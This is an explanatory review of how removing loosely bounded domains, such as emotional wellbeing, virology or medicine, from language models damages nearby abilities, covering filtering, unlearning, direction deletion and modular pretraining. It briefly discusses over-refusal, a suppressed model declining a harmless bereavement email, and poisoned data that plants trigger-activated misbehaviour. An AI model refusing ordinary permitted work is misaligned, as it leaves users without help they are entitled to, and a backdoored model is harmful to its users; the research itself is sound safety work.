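# Capability loss from removing loosely bounded domains from language models

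## What it means to remove a domain from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting a vast body of text, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, they train it on a far smaller set of examples, such as good replies to requests, until it works as an assistant. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model gains its abilities, wanted or not, in pretraining, and that later training mostly draws them out.

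Some of those abilities are unwelcome. A model that can explain how viruses infect cells might help someone build a weapon, and a model that talks fluently about despair might say the wrong thing to a person in crisis. Developers sometimes try to remove a whole subject, or domain, from a model, or to stop the model from engaging with it. Either approach can cause spillover, which is any loss of ability or willingness outside the intended domain. Many papers call this collateral damage.

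A user might ask a model to draft an email telling her manager that her father died on Sunday, that she will be away all week, and that she needs to find someone to give Thursday's presentation. This is a small, ordinary office task, but it is hard to do well without some understanding of grief.

### Four places to intervene

The earliest way to remove a domain is to filter the data before training. Developers run a classifier over the pretraining text and exclude whatever it flags, so that the model never learns from it. They can filter whole documents or individual tokens. Rathi and Radford tried both, and they compared two ways of filtering tokens. One kept the flagged tokens in the text but ignored the model's errors on them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder. A model filtered for emotional wellbeing would have trained on few condolence letters or accounts of mourning, so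 it would have to write the email from whatever it had learned from other text.

Unlearning starts from a trained model and changes its parameters. Developers assemble a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as a sum to minimise:

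J = λ₁ · L(forget) + λ₂ · L(retain) + γ · Ω

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, it is the model's ordinary prediction error with the sign reversed. The second term is the error on the retain set. Ω penalises distance from the original parameters, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the trade-off. Only Ω protects an ability that the retain set does not cover, and some methods leave Ω out.

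A third approach works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Researchers compute a direction in this space that represents a concept, then subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. For an activation h and a direction d of length one, the result is h − (h·d)d. They can do this while the model runs or make the change permanent, as *The Pain Axis* (2026) does by projecting a direction associated with pain out of every matrix that writes to the model's main internal channel.

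Finally, developers can fine-tune the model to decline or deflect. OpenAI trains its models to give a partial or high-level answer where detail could be unsafe. It has also described a change to how ChatGPT handles personal decisions. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving a verdict. Cruder training of this kind might lead a model to offer the bereaved user a kind sentence and a helpline number without writing the email.

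*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method that pretrains a model with a small separate module for each sensitive domain. A developer can later switch off any of these modules.

### How researchers measure the damage

Rathi and Radford wanted a model without medical knowledge, and their tests follow the standard arrangement. Articles from PubMed, a medical database, represented what the model should lose, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers represented what it should keep. They also tested the model on biology papers, which they describe as a canary. Biology is the adjacent set here because it is so close to the forget set that careless filtering would hurt the model's performance on it first.

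They measured loss on each set. A model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among twelve equally likely tokens. Higher values are worse on both measures.

Loss is easy to compute but an imperfect guide to ability. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on different selections of web text. When they kept only the pages that a filter rated most educational, perplexity on ordinary web text worsened from 12.1 to 14.7, yet average accuracy on nine question-answering tests rose from 51.6% to 54.2%. Among those tests, the score on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.9%.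 The filter had also reduced pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% of the text to 1.3%, but that may not be why the score fell, because another selection with more of those pages than the original corpus scored even lower, at 47.6%. The drop may be noise or the effect of something else that the filter changed.

A rise in loss is also hard to interpret on its own, because each further improvement takes more training than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that a model trained on all the data needs to reach the same loss. In one trial, they used two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. A model trained without the stories in the deadlines topic still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, presumably because it had learned most of the language it needed from the other stories.

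### Removal and suppression

Removing a domain from a language model means eliminating the model's ability in that domain. Suppression only stops the model from showing the ability, so a model that refuses to discuss a subject may still retain knowledge of it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should refer only to producing a model (approximately) indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. They say refusal training and output filters pursue different goals and need different names. But developers have a reason to settle for suppression, because true removal often requires changing every parameter and may make the model less useful, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods.

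*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose that a model reports which attributes an input has, and researchers train it to stop reporting attribute B. The output for B becomes small, but a slight change to the model might make it recognise B again. Researchers can check for this by trying to recover what was removed. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 512 sequences from the forgotten domain, about half a million tokens, and measure how far the loss comes back down. They expect that with much more data even a model that never saw the domain would partly recover, so removal has to be judged by how much training recovery takes. Many methods do poorly on checks of this kind. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods and found that most had only suppressed the information, though they worked with image classifiers, not language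 models.

Suppression and removal can cause different kinds of spillover. After suppression, the model could still write the bereavement email but may decline or deflect this harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one, which is called over-refusal. After removal, the model may be unable to write the email even if it doesn't refuse.

Removal also causes a loss of capability that better technique cannot avoid. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If the model learned to reason more generally from them, faithful removal takes that skill away too, unless the model would have learned it from the remaining data anyway. The same would hold for any skill at understanding people that a model learns from letters, memoirs and advice columns.

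### Bounded and diffuse domains

A domain is bounded if people can tell its texts and requests apart from others with few errors. A diffuse domain appears in small amounts across many ordinary texts and requests, so any boundary around it is partly arbitrary. Three tests help show how diffuse a domain is: how often two careful labellers would disagree about what belongs to it, how widely it is scattered through ordinary text, and how many everyday tasks draw on it.

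There is little disagreement about which texts belong to virology. Roland and colleagues could identify virology texts by source, taking papers from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical literature. As Rathi and Radford point out, the word "virus" might instead refer to computer security, but context usually makes the meaning clear.

Setting the boundary of medicine takes more decisions. Rathi and Radford's definition includes virology and neurology but leaves out psychiatry, mental illness, psychology, wellness, pregnancy and childcare. Their classifiers reproduced this definition well, with F1 scores of 0.89 on tokens and 0.94 on documents (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items caught; 1 is perfect). Because those scores measure agreement with labels produced by other AI models, they show that software can apply the definition consistently,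 but not that two doctors would choose the same definition. Removing biology involves a similar choice. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removes biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, compares a weak filter, which drops only articles labelled as biology, with a strict one.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) measured how well people agree on what counts as toxic language. Two specialists, each with over five years' experience, labelled 491 web pages as safe, toxic, or merely about a harmful topic. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team's automatic labeller made errors on pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. On self-harm, the category nearest to emotional wellbeing, only 59% of the pages it marked as toxic were toxic by the specialists' labels, although the sample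 held just 12 such pages.

Labellers would first have to agree on what counts as emotional wellbeing. One might reasonably file a work email about a bereavement under office correspondence, and another might file it under grief. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes how the makers of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, began their forget set by defining a threat model, and notes that for a new domain it is unclear which sources and considerations to use. It can be unclear where even a hazardous domain ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should lose only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. Far more ordinary text falls near the boundary of emotional wellbeing than near the boundary of a hazardous domain.

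Roland and colleagues used about 40 million tokens of virology beside 16 billion tokens of general text, or 0.25%, but that proportion reflects the design of their experiment, not how common virology is on the web. Medical text is scattered surprisingly widely. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, and only half the tokens in those were medical. However, the corpus consists of educational web pages, and by Wettig and colleagues' count, the filter that selects such pages more than doubles the share of health content.

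Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in three web corpora were toxic. Another 3.4% to 10.6% only discussed harmful topics, and an imprecise filter removes these pages by mistake. For example, a keyword filter can flag an article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm".

Wettig and colleagues' scheme of 24 web topics has no category for emotional wellbeing. Mental health falls under Health (6.5% of the corpus), relationships under Social Life (4.8%) and spirituality under Religion (4.8%). Each page is labelled only with its most prominent topic, so an account of moving house after a divorce could well be labelled Home & Hobbies. When the corpus is sorted by format instead, personal blogs make up 22.9% of it. The shares vary between corpora. *FLUX* (2026), which sorts a newer corpus by the same approach, reports 9.53% for Health. Emotional wellbeing is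 scattered through conversations too. OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

**Everyday use.** Few people need virology in their daily work, but many ask about symptoms. Hardly anyone needs a model to produce abuse, but moderators, historians and novelists need one that recognises it. Estimates of how often people use models for emotional wellbeing depend on what is counted. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users have mental-health-related conversations. Chatterji and colleagues, using ChatGPT message data, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. Although one figure is a share of users and the other of messages, both count conversations about feelings. The bereavement email would probably be classed as writing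 and left out.

The four subjects fall on a scale from bounded to diffuse, with virology near one end and emotional wellbeing near the other. Medicine and toxic language are harder to place. Medicine is easier to label but may well be more scattered, so their order depends partly on which of these two tests a developer cares about.

### The email, and three meanings of "emotional"

Much of a good reply to the bereaved user is office routine, such as a subject line, the dates of absence, and a request for cover on Thursday. Other choices depend on understanding her situation. The draft should be short, because she has little energy to edit it. It should state the death in one plain sentence, without details her manager doesn't need, and it should not apologise for the inconvenience. The model should offer her brief sympathy outside the email, and it should write the draft without first sending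 her a list of questions.

A model that had lost this understanding would probably still write a grammatical email, but the email might open by hoping that the manager is having a great week. Models sometimes give a wrong answer, rather than no answer, when they lack knowledge. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical text, attributed botulism to bullying and peer pressure.

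"Emotional" can refer to at least three things here, and a developer might want to remove one and keep the others. The first is competence with a user's feelings, which shapes the email a model drafts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts to increase this competence by teaching a model to recognise distress and respond with care. The second is warmth of tone, which is separate because a gushing reply can misjudge the moment and a brisk one can suit it. The third is emotion that the model expresses about itself, as when it tells the user that it is heartbroken, and a model could lose this habit and still write the same email.

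Experiments on models' internals mostly concern how models express emotion. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply weakens a model's internal signal for an emotion it has been prompted to express, and that switching off many more adds little. In *The Pain Axis*, pushing activations along the pain direction makes models voice distress, while removing the direction leaves their measured baseline behaviour unchanged. Neither result shows whether competence with other people's feelings is as easy to isolate, and it may not separate cleanly from expression. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) discusses 171 representations of emotion concepts that Anthropic researchers found in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These follow the emotional tone of the conversation and also influence what the model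 writes, so deleting them could affect both how it interprets a user's feelings and how it sounds.

No published experiment appears to have compared the damage from removing emotional wellbeing, a diffuse domain, with the damage from removing a narrow hazard. The nearest attempt, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), deletes the whole set of emotion directions from the activations of two small models. Accuracy at labelling text as positive or negative fell by 2.39 percentage points more than after a random deletion of equal strength in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, and by 1.10 points more in the one with 3 billion. The emotion directions overlap heavily with those for sentiment, which may explain part of the drop, and labelling sentiment is a very different task from writing a usable email.

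A direct comparison would apply the same method to the same model twice, once for each kind of domain, and remove a similar amount of text both times, because a larger loss might otherwise only reflect removing more text. It would also have to test tasks like the email, where the domain matters but is not the topic.

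## Theory: why removal should damage what lies nearby

Removing emotional wellbeing from a model's knowledge could also remove its ability to write an office email about a bereavement, for two reasons. First, a classifier might put harmless emails of this kind in the forget set, and the model would then lose whatever it had learned from them. Second, the model may use the same internal features to follow a memoir about mourning and to write a tactful note to a manager. Removing those features damages both abilities, even if the forget set contains only memoirs.

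Better labels would solve the first problem but would not help with the second. For a bounded domain, a developer can improve the labels by raising the classifier's precision, the share of flagged text that belongs to the domain. For a diffuse domain, the labels can improve only to a limited extent, because careful people disagree about what belongs.

A badly balanced forget set can also make the second problem worse. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, worked with social media posts labelled by sentiment and by dialect, which stood in for the writer's race. They removed the racial information from a model's representations of the posts while trying to preserve the sentiment. In one version of the data, 80% of the happy posts were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English.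 The more uneven the mix, the more the removal reduced sentiment accuracy. A forget set for emotional wellbeing would probably be uneven too, because texts about feelings are often informal and in the first person. A method that learns the domain from them may also remove some of the model's ability to handle informal, first-person writing.

### What a deletion takes from its neighbours

The usual account of shared structure is geometric. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear model in which each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more than d features, which is called superposition, but some of the directions then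 have to overlap.

Suppose that a developer deletes a direction v, of length one, from an activation h. If θ is the angle between them, the squared length of what remains is

|h|² · (1 − cos²θ)

Deleting the direction v removes a share cos²θ of a neighbouring feature's squared length, where θ is the angle between the feature's direction and v. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 loses 4%, and one with a cosine of 0.7 loses 49%. The signal a later layer would read along the feature's own direction falls by the same percentages. Damage therefore rises steeply with closeness to v, since a cosine 3.5 times as large means about 12 times the loss.

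If the developer deletes k directions at right angles to one another, a feature loses a fraction of its squared length equal to the sum of its squared cosines with those directions. For a random feature in a model with d dimensions, this fraction averages k/d. With 4,096 dimensions, deleting one direction removes about 0.02%, and deleting 400 removes about 10%. Real features may overlap about as little on average, though they are not random. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in the matrix that turns a language model's final activations into scores for each token, the mean squared overlap between directions is roughly one divided by the width. Deleting a single direction should therefore barely affect most of a model's features but seriously damage the few that lie close to it.

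Small losses can add up, though. A feature with a cosine of 0.2 to each of ten deleted directions loses 40%. The ability to write a tactful work email might be only loosely related to each of grief, guilt, loneliness, embarrassment and reassurance, and still suffer badly if a developer removes them all.

### Why a diffuse domain should cost more

By this calculation, removing a diffuse domain should damage other capabilities more than removing a bounded one if it requires removing more directions and if more features lie close to those directions.

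*LEACE* (2023) presents a method that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It removes at most one fewer direction than the concept has classes, so a yes-or-no concept requires removing only one. Erasing the 18 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model, meant removing 17 of its 768 dimensions. An older method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

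The number of directions to delete therefore depends on what the developer wants to remove. Deleting one direction would stop a linear classifier from telling emotional text from other text, but the model could still tell grief from relief. Removing distinctions as fine as those among the 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could require deleting up to 170 directions, about 4% of the total in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A narrow branch of virology presumably has fewer distinctions to remove, although nobody seems to have counted them.

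The choice of directions also matters. When *LEACE* deleted part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A model that predicts tokens only from how common they are would score 2.90, so the deletion erased almost half of LLaMA's advantage over such a model. Part of speech is about as diffuse as a feature can be, because every word has one.

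Deleting gender, a two-class concept, from BERT's representations of short biographies did much less harm. Accuracy at identifying professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The comparison is loose, since the gender test used a different model and measure and changed only the last layer. *LEACE* suggests trying the every-layer procedure on concepts much narrower than part of speech, which would be a fairer test of whether removing bounded domains does less damage.

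### What the arithmetic assumes

The first assumption is that later layers read features linearly. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share a single dimension and each is rarely active. Any linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained, but a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of both. A network that reads features this way might recover a neighbour that would be half lost under a linear readout. This works only if the two features are rarely active together, which is more likely for virology than for feelings. Thorough removal may also have to take out more than the linear count suggests, because Akbari and colleagues show that nonlinear classifiers can recover a concept after linear methods have deleted it.

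The second assumption is that the network does not repair the damage later on. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues switched off one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single attention heads (parts of a layer) and to ordinary pretraining text, but describes the repair as imperfect and noisy.

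Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair was there all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and in each they turned down the signal from the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Then they measured the contribution E of later components to the verdict:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent), "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number for each component. Of 81 later components across the four models, 68 reliably responded to the signal, and γ was negative in 52 of those. These 52 push against the signal in the intact model, so deleting the signal also removes their opposition, and part of the verdict survives. The other 16 pass the signal on, so deleting it weakens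 them too.

If other features behave the same way, the network would offset some of a neighbour's loss and amplify the rest. This offsetting would also restore part of the domain the developer meant to remove, so it does not obviously favour the neighbours.

The geometric argument applies most directly to edits that delete directions from activations. A model trained on filtered data learns a different arrangement of features from the start, so the projection arithmetic is at best an analogy there.

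### When losing an ability is what removal means

Yoon and colleagues judge unlearning against a reference model retrained without the forget set. This standard leads to another argument for spillover, one that doesn't depend on geometry. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce slightly different reference models. Exact unlearning has to match the probability distribution of these models, while approximate unlearning only has to come within a stated distance of it.

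This is why, in their example of the worked mathematics solutions, faithful removal can also remove general reasoning skill. They call such a skill a derived capability. A method that preserves a derived capability the reference model lacks may be very useful, but it leaves some of the forget set's influence in place.

This conclusion may seem perverse when the ability is mathematical reasoning or tact, but it seems natural when someone has poisoned the training data with examples that make the model misbehave whenever it sees a certain trigger. That misbehaviour is also a derived capability, and a developer who unlearns the poisoned examples wants it gone. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it.

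Spillover is therefore an error only when the reference model can do something the unlearned model cannot. If the reference model learned from other text how to write the bereavement email, then unlearning has damaged a model that cannot write it. Otherwise, the loss is part of what the developer asked for. Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts, arguing that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state a deleted fact if it also appears in the remaining data.

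However, the definition takes the forget set as given. If a classifier wrongly puts harmless office emails in it, the reference model never sees them either, so an unlearned model that writes them badly still passes the test. Comparison with a retrained model can therefore reveal damage from shared structure but not damage from labelling. Detecting damage from labelling requires knowing what the developer wanted, including whether condolence letters belonged in the forget set. A developer who wants a model to stay out of emotional wellbeing usually starts from a policy rather than a list of documents, and Yoon and colleagues place such goals outside unlearning altogether.

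Information theory puts a number on the size of the request. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers a representation X, a concept A, and the representation Z that remains after erasure. If Z carries no information about A, the information it retains about X satisfies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The paper assumes that X fully determines A, so erasure loses at least the entropy of A. A yes-or-no label that applies to one text in 400 has an entropy of about 0.025 bits. One that applies to a quarter of all texts has about 0.81 bits, or 32 times as much. Erasing a more widespread concept therefore removes more information, even with a perfect method. But this minimum loss is information about the concept itself, so only losses beyond it count as spillover. The paper adds that the limit may be unreachable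 for a given set of data.

### A limit for image generators

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derive a minimum amount of spillover for models that generate images from text. They treat each concept as a region of activation space, made up of the activations of all prompts that produce it. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, after a slight thickening of every region. Suppose that an edited model draws the target with probability at most ε, whatever the prompt. The average shift γ in the activations of prompts for other concepts then satisfies

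γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After removal, it must do so with probability at most ε, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region, and their prompts that land in the shared part have to move just as far. With the team's estimate of 0.174 for L and an ε of 5%, the minimum move is about 5.5 units. The average shift is then at least 4.4 units for horse, where κ is about 0.81, and 1.5 for castle, where κ is about 0.27.

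The third step assumes that prompts for other concepts land in the shared part at least a fraction κ of the time. This is questionable because κ is a share of the target's region, and most other concepts may lie nowhere near that region. Of the other 64 concepts in the team's test vocabulary, seven are close neighbours of horse, and the team reports negligible overlap with the rest. If prompts were spread evenly over those 64 concepts, at most 11% could land in the shared part, far fewer than 81%. The bound is more believable for close neighbours, which are also where the team looked for damage.

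Researchers tested 13 erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. STEREO, the method that damaged neighbouring concepts most, shows the pattern best. The researchers erased five concepts, one at a time, and measured how well the model could still draw each one's neighbours, as a percentage of its original success.

| Erased concept | Estimated κ | Neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
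| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 |

On average over the five concepts, no method scored above 90% on erasure while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. When the team added five more targets and averaged over four methods, preservation still fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

The choice of neighbours makes the table harder to interpret. The neighbours for dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that cannot draw dogs should not be able to draw beagles, so the score of 1.81 largely shows that the erasure worked. Castle's neighbours included cathedral and manor, which are different kinds of building. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how many of each target's neighbours are examples of the target. A test on emotional wellbeing would face the same problem with the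 bereavement email, which one person would count as a neighbour and another as part of the target.

The main idea should carry over to text. In any network whose behaviour changes smoothly with its activations, an edit strong enough to suppress a domain must change that domain's activations, and it will probably affect whatever else shares them. The numbers do not carry over, since even within one image model the estimate of κ for castle is 0.27 halfway through generating an image and 0.77 at an earlier step. The team also tested only physical objects. Software can check fairly reliably whether a picture contains a horse, which is much easier than checking whether a paragraph shows an understanding of grief.

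### The case for expecting little damage

Large models may have enough spare dimensions to keep domains apart, because chance overlap shrinks as a model gets wider. In the toy model that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses, every feature is represented once the width passes a critical value, and beyond that point the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width.

Akbari and colleagues found some support for this in real models. Removing gender from representations of biographies reduced accuracy on professions less in a Llama model and a DeepSeek model than in the older BERT and GPT-2. In the DeepSeek model, complete removal did only mild harm when profession labels guided the method. They suggest that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world. The loss also depends on the removal method. *Principled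 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports improvements of roughly 18 and 13 percentage points in accuracy on professions at essentially the same level of erasure.

However, extra width mainly reduces accidental overlap. Grief and consolation probably overlap because they help to predict the same words, and there is no obvious reason why training a wider model would separate them. In the part-of-speech experiment, removal did more damage to larger LLaMA models, raising loss by 1.04 bits per byte in the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.18 in the 13-billion model and 1.34 in the 30-billion model. This is not a clean test of size, because larger models also have more layers and the procedure deletes information at each one.

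Akbari and colleagues' best results also depended on naming the skill to preserve in advance, and the damage was greater without profession labels. A developer can list professions, but would struggle to list every task that draws on an understanding of feelings. Null-space projection has the same weakness. It confines an edit to directions that the retain set does not use, so it protects only what the retain set covers.

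The other reason to expect little damage is that a model can learn one skill from many sources. It might learn tact from novels, customer service transcripts and letters of resignation without training on any text about wellbeing. In that case the reference model would have the skill, and a good removal method could leave it intact.

But the same abundance makes a diffuse domain harder to remove. A narrow filter may leave enough scattered text for the model to learn the domain anyway, while a filter broad enough to prevent this would also remove many of the texts that teach tact. The problem should be milder for virology, because little outside the specialist literature teaches it in any depth.

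## Pretraining experiments: leaving out biology, medicine and virology

The most direct way to find out what a model loses when a domain is removed is to train it from scratch twice, once on all the data and once without the domain's text. The second model is the kind of reference model that Yoon and colleagues use to judge unlearning. If it cannot do something that the first model can, the cause must be the missing text or the randomness of training, because nobody has edited the model afterwards. Each comparison requires at least one extra training run, and researchers have mostly made them for technical subjects, whose texts are easier to label. Four experiments left out virology, hazardous biology, all of biology, and medicine, listed here roughly from narrowest to broadest.

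### Virology in a removable module

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total, from each of four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. For comparison, they trained five models on data filtered in the ordinary way, one without any of the specialist domains and four with one domain each.

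The paper's own method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), imitates all five models with a single training run. It adds a small group of neurons for each specialist domain to every layer, beside a much larger general group. When the model trains on virology papers, it predicts with the general neurons and the virology module together. Training always updates the module but updates the general parameters only half the time. When the model trains on general text, the general parameters are updated, and a randomly chosen module is also used in one batch out of five so that the model learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology module after training should leave a model much like one that never trained on the virology papers.

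Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general parameters as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text. But the experiments froze them only half the time, a compromise that affects the compute ratio, the team's main measure.

To calculate this ratio, the researchers record the loss of a baseline model, trained on all the data, about 100 times during its training. They then fit a curve:

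L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that differ between test sets. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss:

s(L) = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the tested model divided by the same number for the finished baseline. A perfect method would score at least 1 on everything it keeps and 0 on everything it removes. The ratio magnifies small differences in loss. For example, if α were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a loss 5% above the baseline's would give a ratio of about 0.61.

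At 800 million parameters, the filtered models averaged a ratio of 0.99 on general text, and GRAM did nearly as well. Turning on the virology module raised the ratio on virology to about 0.98 and did not change the ratio on general text. In a smaller trial with 200 million parameters, deleting modules left a ratio of about 0.7 on the removed domains.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary English, so the ratio can be as high as 0.7 even though the model has barely learned the subject. The researchers coloured the words in a few sample sentences by how much the loss on each word rose after removal. In a sentence about a herpes virus, the loss rose mainly on terms such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly changed on ordinary words. They picked these sentences as illustrations, so the pattern may be less clear elsewhere.

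The team also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the specialist share of the data constant. As the models grew, the ratio on removed domains fell with both GRAM and filtering, while results on general text stayed near the baseline. One possible reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn just as well from other text, while larger models learn more of what is particular to virology. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

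It is less clear what these models lose elsewhere. The team did not test an adjacent set, such as immunology or general biology, and an average of 0.99 over web pages, code and papers could hide a loss there. One result at 400 million parameters hints at a wider loss. A model trained without any specialist text scored 0.92 on general text, but one trained with half the labels missing, when some specialist text passed the filter, scored 0.99. Roland and colleagues think the difference is probably due to transfer, meaning that training on specialist text also improves performance elsewhere. However, the filtered models with 800 million parameters show no loss of this size.

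The team's trials on children's stories show a similar trade-off. They treated four story topics as specialist domains and varied how often those stories could update the general parameters. Always allowing these updates, rather than never, raised the model's score on the other stories from 0.90 to 0.97. It also raised the score on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, because the general parameters had learned more about them.

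### Hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and flagged any training document that contained two or more of them. A classifier could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

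Their strong filter removed every flagged document without this review, which cut 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality corpus used at the end of training. Their weak filter did the same for the main corpus but included the review for the smaller one, removing only 4.96% of it. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so training on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text.

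The team used WMDP to test the models for hazardous knowledge. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on its biology questions, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

The researchers tested general ability with common-sense and reading tests and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They describe the effects as minor and report no apparent net loss outside biology. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same models, they add that the strong filter slightly lowered MMLU scores. They were surprised that discarding about a tenth of the data did so little harm.

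The adjacent set was high-school and college biology. The team excluded virology and medical genetics from both the adjacent and general sets because these subjects overlap with WMDP. This is reasonable, since a model without hazardous biology ought to do worse on some virology questions, but it means the tests skipped the subjects where spillover was most likely.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models questions along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did almost as well as the baseline, so they could still read and reason about biology without knowing many of its facts. A similar remedy is harder to imagine for a model that doesn't understand grief. A prompt could supply advice on writing about a death, but the model would still have to judge how the advice applied to this user and her manager.

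### All of biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned a topic to each article, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

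The researchers compared both filters with a method of their own, selective gradient masking. Gradients are the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter, and the method controls which of them take effect:

1. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 other internal units.
2. When the model reads a biology article, the whole network makes the predictions. The researchers then set the gradients outside the reserved part to zero, so only that part learns.
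3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switch off the reserved part while the model reads, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. For the remaining articles, they train the whole network in the usual way, in case some of these contain biology too.
5. After training, they set every reserved parameter to zero.

The fourth step is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. The team tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the part of the network that was kept learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved part began to specialise in Spanish, it absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish too. GRAM also copes better than filtering with missing labels. With half the labels missing, its ratio on the removed domains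 was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. But Spanish and virology papers both have distinctive vocabularies, and nobody has shown that unlabelled passages about grief would collect in a reserved part in the same way.

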